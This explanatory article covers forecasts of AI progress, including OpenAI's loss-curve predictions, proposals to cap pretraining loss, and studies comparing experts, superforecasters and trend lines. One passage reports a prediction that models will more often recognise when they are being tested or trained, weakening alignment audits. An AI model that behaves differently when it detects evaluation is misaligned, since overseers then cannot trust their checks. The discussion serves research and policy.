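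A vague forecast can still be useful. A government that expects a major new ability within a year can prepare by testing more broadly and more often, even if it doesn't know whether the ability will be in biology or hacking. But such a forecast is very hard to score, because Pachocki's supporters can count any impressive result in his range as a success. His post also contains a narrower prediction that outsiders could check. He expects the main methods of auditing a model's alignment to work less well at these losses, and models to recognise more often that they are being tested or trained.

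Models with similar losses can also differ in ability. GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss but very different scores, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also had similar losses. If closed models at a fixed loss improve by 6.9 ECI points a year, as the open-weight models Ivanov studied did, a model that reaches a loss of 0.69 in late 2028 would score about 10 points higher than one that reaches it in spring 2027. A forecast based on loss therefore also needs a date and some idea of how post-training will have changed by then.

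### Anthropic's answer

Kaplan, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws, replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but was more doubtful about using it to measure overall capability, because loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Pachocki agrees that it does, so the two differ mainly over how much of a model's ability the loss captures.

The two companies' losses aren't comparable because the companies used different texts and different tokenizers. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word, which makes its loss per token look lower. For example, two models might give a line of code the same overall probability, with a negative logarithm of 9.0. If one company splits the line into 10 tokens and the other splits it into 13, the first would report a loss of 0.90 and the second 0.69. The second model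 would appear to have reached Pachocki's range, although it predicts the line no better than the first.

Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this problem, and Ivanov made a similar adjustment for the open-weight models. The companies would still need to test on the same text, which is difficult to arrange because that text has to stay out of everyone's training data. The main advantage of a company's private code is that no other company has it, and sharing the code would remove that advantage.

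Pachocki proposed that companies agree to limits, including not going below certain losses, until they can monitor their models better. The usefulness of a loss limit would depend on the accuracy of the forecast behind it. Ivanov calculates that capping the loss could at most halve the speed of progress, because post-training would continue. This assumes that the open-weight results carry over to the leading companies. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support a cap but consider other ways of slowing development better.

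They list four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges, one of which is that nobody knows the floor. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.67, a model at 0.69 would have almost no removable loss left, and the range might take far longer to reach than any straight-line projection would give. They add that companies could manipulate the measure. Both they and Ivanov give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, however capable it was.

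Lorica reports two of Anthropic's objections to a limit. A limit would give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and companies could spend the wait finding better ways to train. If they did find them, the published loss would stay flat while untried improvements accumulated, much as gw thinks happened at OpenAI before 2026.

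## Experts, superforecasters and trend lines compared

To find out whether specialists as a group forecast AI better than other people, researchers have to ask both groups the same questions and wait for the outcomes. Disputes among specialists, such as the one over OpenAI's loss curve, can't show this.

In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb (2022) reviewed every study they could find, in any field, that compared the two groups. They found few, and most had serious weaknesses. In the best study, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. The reviewers suggested, with only 40% confidence, that expertise might be more useful in machine learning, because people need to understand scaling laws to forecast with them.

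### Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, set up a contest in August 2021 on Hypermind, a site where professional forecasters compete for money. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. (The MMLU forecast that Chinchilla overtook a year early came from this contest.) The first year went like this:

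| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | Classifying images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened, and the forecasters did not expect 50% until 2025. Google's Minerva model beat their forecast of 12.7% with a result published on the day the forecasts fell due. If Google had published it a day later, the forecast would have been too high.

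Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job. The prizes came to only about $20 per person for each question, and Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty people could express. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast, without that limit, from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and an interest in AI. The score models reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

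He thought the experts would have done worse. The contest's forecast of 52% on MATH by 2025 had struck him as surprisingly high, and he believed most machine-learning researchers expected slower progress than he did. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. But these were only impressions, since hardly any researchers had recorded a numerical forecast.

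A trend line would not have helped with MATH, because there were almost no past scores to extend. A commenter on Steinhardt's results suggested looking instead at what usually happens to a new benchmark. On Lambada, for example, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. This comparison would at least have justified a much wider forecast range.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for the following June, with his reasons. Models then reached 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, so neither result was a surprise. Hypermind's forecasters had predicted 72.5% on MMLU, and the result was again far outside their range. Steinhardt's technical knowledge had helped him spot the problem in advance. He said their figure looked too low because combining the methods behind Minerva and Chinchilla would already give about 74.2%.

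His reasons were only partly right. For MATH he had listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better prompting, and thought that together they could easily add 14 points. The actual gain was 18 points, and he had forgotten that new models would also train on more data. He concluded that experts can forecast well if they write down numbers and have something at stake, and that their casual remarks deserve less trust. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, was not made up of experts but did about as well as he did.

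### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest direct comparison began the same summer. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who made forecasts about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics, tried to persuade one another, and then revised their answers. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. Four of them concerned AI benchmarks or competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

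| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters by much more. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both had detailed theories of AI, had also made forecasts about the Olympiad early in 2022. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal by 2025, almost the same as the experts' figure, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

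Over all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

The AI results are weaker evidence for expertise than they appear, because the four outcomes were related. The same few language models pushed up the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and mathematical ability matters for both MATH and the Olympiad. On each question, the experts gave the actual outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if the outcomes were independent, but the odds are closer to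 3 to 1 if they amount to a single event.

The experts' record on green technology suggests another explanation:

| Quantity in 2024 | Experts | Superforecasters | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air (million tonnes a year) | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

On climate, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts were further off. People who expected every technology to improve quickly would also forecast better on AI and worse on climate. But the AI and climate experts were presumably mostly different people, so specialists may tend to expect a lot from their own field, an expectation that happened to be right for AI.

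Part of the AI experts' advantage also seems to have been early knowledge of published results. In the first round, the superforecasters gave a 5% chance that models would score above 55% on MATH by 2024, although Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time those forecasts were due. Steinhardt thinks the superforecasters had missed this result and some of the experts had seen it. Generalists can acquire such knowledge once someone points it out, and the superforecasters raised their estimates considerably in the second round. At least one participant cited Steinhardt's blog as a warning against underestimating progress.

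Individual experts and superforecasters were less accurate than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence of an advantage over the no-change rule but not over the trend rule.

These results combine all subjects. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Questions about AI benchmarks fit neither description, and a forecast that MATH scores would stay the same would have been very wrong. The tournament is therefore weaker evidence for trend lines in AI than the overall result suggests.

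Forecasts about AI do not always underestimate progress. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites an earlier analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions about AI, which found weak and inconclusive signs that the crowd had expected faster progress than occurred. Those questions date from before July 2021, and many of the large surprises came afterwards.

### The AI Digest survey

A survey run by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, tested people who follow AI closely and expect it to advance quickly. At about the end of 2024, 421 people forecast the next year. Of these, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

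| Benchmark | Best score after o3's announcement | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the forecasts were off by about 10 points on average. A forecast of no change from the scores after o3 would have been off by about 30. Nobody entered a trend line in the survey, but forecasters' explanations suggest that one would have helped with the largest error, which was on Cybench. Epoch AI found that some people whose Cybench forecasts were too low had relied on how hard the tasks looked instead of extending past scores. Others expected companies to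 avoid publishing high scores because these might suggest that their models were dangerous.

People with different views about the long run were about equally accurate in forecasting benchmark scores. Those who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 predicted higher scores than the rest. Those who expected this to happen later were slightly more accurate, but the difference could be due to chance.

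The same forecasters had more trouble predicting consequences outside the benchmarks. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for hacking, 65% for autonomous action and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. Those answers have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, though three questions are too few to judge anyone by. Epoch AI thinks the forecasters erred on weapons mainly by underestimating how much models could help people without specialist training.

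Revenue was a bigger surprise. The forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning a combined $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting point of $4.7 billion. Starting from the better figure of $6.4 billion would not have closed the gap, because many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple each year, and tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. Cotra, who came third in the survey overall, predicted about $17 billion. The forecasters overestimated public concern about technology. The median forecaster expected 2% of Americans to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

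No one can fully score its 2026 successor until the end of the year, but Cotra checked ten of her own predictions for 2026 five months early, in Planned Obsolescence (2026). One was that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. She had thought that summer's run of new theorems clearly proved her wrong, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

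In June 2025, FRI began a larger and more regular test, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer new questions each month. The 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

The experts generally expected more progress than the public, and about as much as the superforecasters or slightly more. Their forecasts did not differ systematically between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. This counts against the idea that technical knowledge makes much difference, since a computer scientist presumably knows far more than an economist about how models work. One possible reason for the similarity is that they all read the same news. The survey also gives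 everyone past figures for many of the questions, which reduces the advantage of knowing the field.

Disagreement within each group was much larger than the gaps between groups. A quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at over 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems, including Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, that each carry a million-dollar prize.

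Most of LEAP's questions run to 2030 or later, but events have already overtaken several short-range answers:

| Question | Median expert | Median superforecaster | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score in 2026 on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 14% | | At least 33%, soon after the survey closed |
| Longest 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
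| AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 | 10% chance | About the same | OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes in September 2026 |
| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 | Several models about level by July 2026 |

The first result, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, is less dramatic than it looks. A commenter there points out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five (33%), and that earlier models had together already solved three. Even so, a model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more only about 5% of the time. The experts had expected a score of 33% at the end of 2030.

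When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. If it doubled every seven months, METR's original long-run rate, it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which was also the median expert's answer. If it doubled every four months, it would reach 6.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

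For later dates, both groups forecast slower progress than either trend line implied. Asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours, the superforecasters said 2028, the experts 2030 and the public 2037. Starting from 1.5 hours, the horizon would reach eight hours in September 2027 at the slower rate and February 2027 at the faster one. The two groups may have expected the trend to slow, as You and Ord did, or distrusted a straight extrapolation on principle.

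The Millennium question produced the clearest clash between kinds of expertise. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), people who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year or 18 months. People who gave low probabilities mostly didn't mention this or dismissed companies' claims about themselves. One expert cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. Many low forecasters thought that current kinds of language models could not solve one, and several said that entirely new architectures would be needed.

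Low forecasters also used base rates. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years, or 0.04 a year. If that rate continued, the chance of another solution from anyone, with or without AI, would be about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The median expert's probabilities for a solution by AI were 10%, 20% and 60%, so the first two were almost the same as a base rate that ignores AI. The base rate was a poor guide because the tools had changed, and someone who understood how fast they were improving had good reason not to rely on it.

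Knowing the mathematics also mattered. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's solution drew heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, which differed radically from the methods most mathematicians were using. Closely related results that another AI-assisted team announced 12 hours earlier also drew heavily on that strategy. A forecaster who knew of it had a reason to rate Navier–Stokes as more solvable than its age suggested. Knowledge of language models alone would not provide that reason.

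ForecastBench compares the accuracy of AI systems with that of superforecasters. The superforecasters are the specialists on this subject, and they expected AI to overtake them sooner than anyone else did. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) explains that many of them expected AI to win early because of how the test works. The test uses a human baseline from 2024, includes many questions about weather, sport and financial data, and gives AI developers repeated attempts, so one system may pass by luck. These forecasters used their knowledge of the test to predict its result, but they did not expect AI to match them at their job.

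The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on that test. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, disputes in *Not So Fast* that the models have caught up in practice. It says it has not found them equal to its superforecasters in client work, though it admits the sample is small.

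### Distant milestones

Nobody can yet score forecasts of human-level AI, and results on nearer questions don't show whose distant forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between people's short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament and their beliefs about long-term risks. Forecasts of distant milestones also depend heavily on how the question is framed.

In a late 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. For full automation of every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is roughly a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. At least one of them is an unreliable guide to what researchers expect, and the survey doesn't show which.

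Small differences in a question's conditions matter too. LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. A similar question that opened on Metaculus in 2024 requires the AI to work alone and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. In June 2026 the median answer of its 17 forecasters was December 2035. OpenAI's solution three months later would count for LEAP long before it could meet the Metaculus conditions.

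One LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. But the question asked experts to predict how LEAP's panelists would judge progress in 2030, which is different from asking how likely each scenario was. If every expert were certain that progress would be moderate but that 23% of the panel would call it rapid, the average answer would still be 23%. FRI corrected its report after titotal and others pointed out the problem.

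For its survey of April and May 2026, LEAP defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, while costing no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047.

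Reports of these dates can leave out the assumption that AGI will come at all. An expert who gives an 80% chance of AGI this century, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it does come, gives only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The panel's median answers also included a 75% chance by 2065 on the same assumption. For an expert who gave those median answers, the overall chance would reach 50% in about 2057.

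The superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts on several questions, whereas in the 2022 tournament the experts expected faster progress. The experts then gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%. LEAP's experts are a different and broader group, which may explain part of the reversal. But LEAP also asked the same people twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's historical importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about where the experts' had started, and the experts' average rose less, from 7.86 to 8.06.

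### Company insiders

People inside the leading companies usually expect faster progress than LEAP's experts do. In surveys that Anthropic published in October 2026, 91% of its responding staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so they differed mostly about the future. Staff know about unreleased models and planned training runs. They also chose to work at a company founded on the belief that AI will be powerful, and many own shares in it.

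Dated predictions test insiders' foresight better than surveys of expectations do, but few insiders have made predictions precise enough to score. In March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and essentially all of it within a year. Ryan Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research that November, concluded that the 90% prediction had not come true by September. He thought that AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's engineers committed by then, but staff reported that it sped up their work by only 20% to 40%. Even if the prediction had come true on time, anyone who took "90% of code" to mean 90% of the work would have overestimated the practical effect.

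Anthropic also told the US government in March 2025 to expect "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It described a system that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can work on its own for days or weeks. Anthropic wrote in one version of the statement that such systems "will" emerge and in another that they "could", so it might have meant a probability anywhere from a quarter to well over a half. Greenblatt gave the prediction a 6% chance and proposed counting it as false if AI still can't automate AI research by July 2027.

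Because that date was so far off, he worked out what should happen along the way. He took the events of *AI 2027* and compressed them to fit Anthropic's date:

| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Engineering tasks that AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | One day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
| December 2026 | | Virtually all research engineering |

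Greenblatt assumed that a model's time horizon on a company's own engineering work is half its horizon on METR's tasks. A one-day task then corresponds to a METR horizon of about 16 hours, and in May METR published a horizon of 17.4 hours for Mythos Preview. So Anthropic's path was close to schedule in the spring, which Greenblatt had not expected, since his own extrapolation reached 16 hours at the end of the year. By the same conversion, the June step corresponds to a horizon of about 160 hours, more than three further doublings, and METR published no new horizons that summer that could show whether it happened.

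Estimates of the speed-up differ. Anthropic's staff estimated their own at 4 in 2026, not far below the path, while Kokotajlo's estimate was 2. On the December step, the models in Epoch AI's test that summer and autumn were still far from inventing a good training method unaided, though that is harder than engineering. Anthropic's prediction therefore looks likely to miss its date, but it was a better guide to the first half of 2026 than a 6% chance would suggest.

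When Hassabis made his remark about the Millennium problems, he had Navier–Stokes in mind, and a solution arrived 20 months later, just outside his range of 12 to 18 months. A different company found it, so he was wrong about his own team but nearly right about how close the problem was to being solved. Most LEAP experts, who could have read his statement, gave it little weight. This is only one success, however, and people remember bold predictions that come true more readily than those that don't.

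Optimistic predictions help executives raise money and recruit staff, so it is reasonable to discount what they say. But guessing at companies' motives can also make a forecast worse. In the AI Digest survey, many respondents lowered their Cybench forecasts because they expected companies to hide dangerous abilities, and those forecasts were 20 points too low. Companies also have conflicting incentives, because warning of powerful AI may invite regulation as well as investment.

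Insiders with the best information often can't take part in public forecasting tests. One forecaster who entered both Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score for months before OpenAI released the model.
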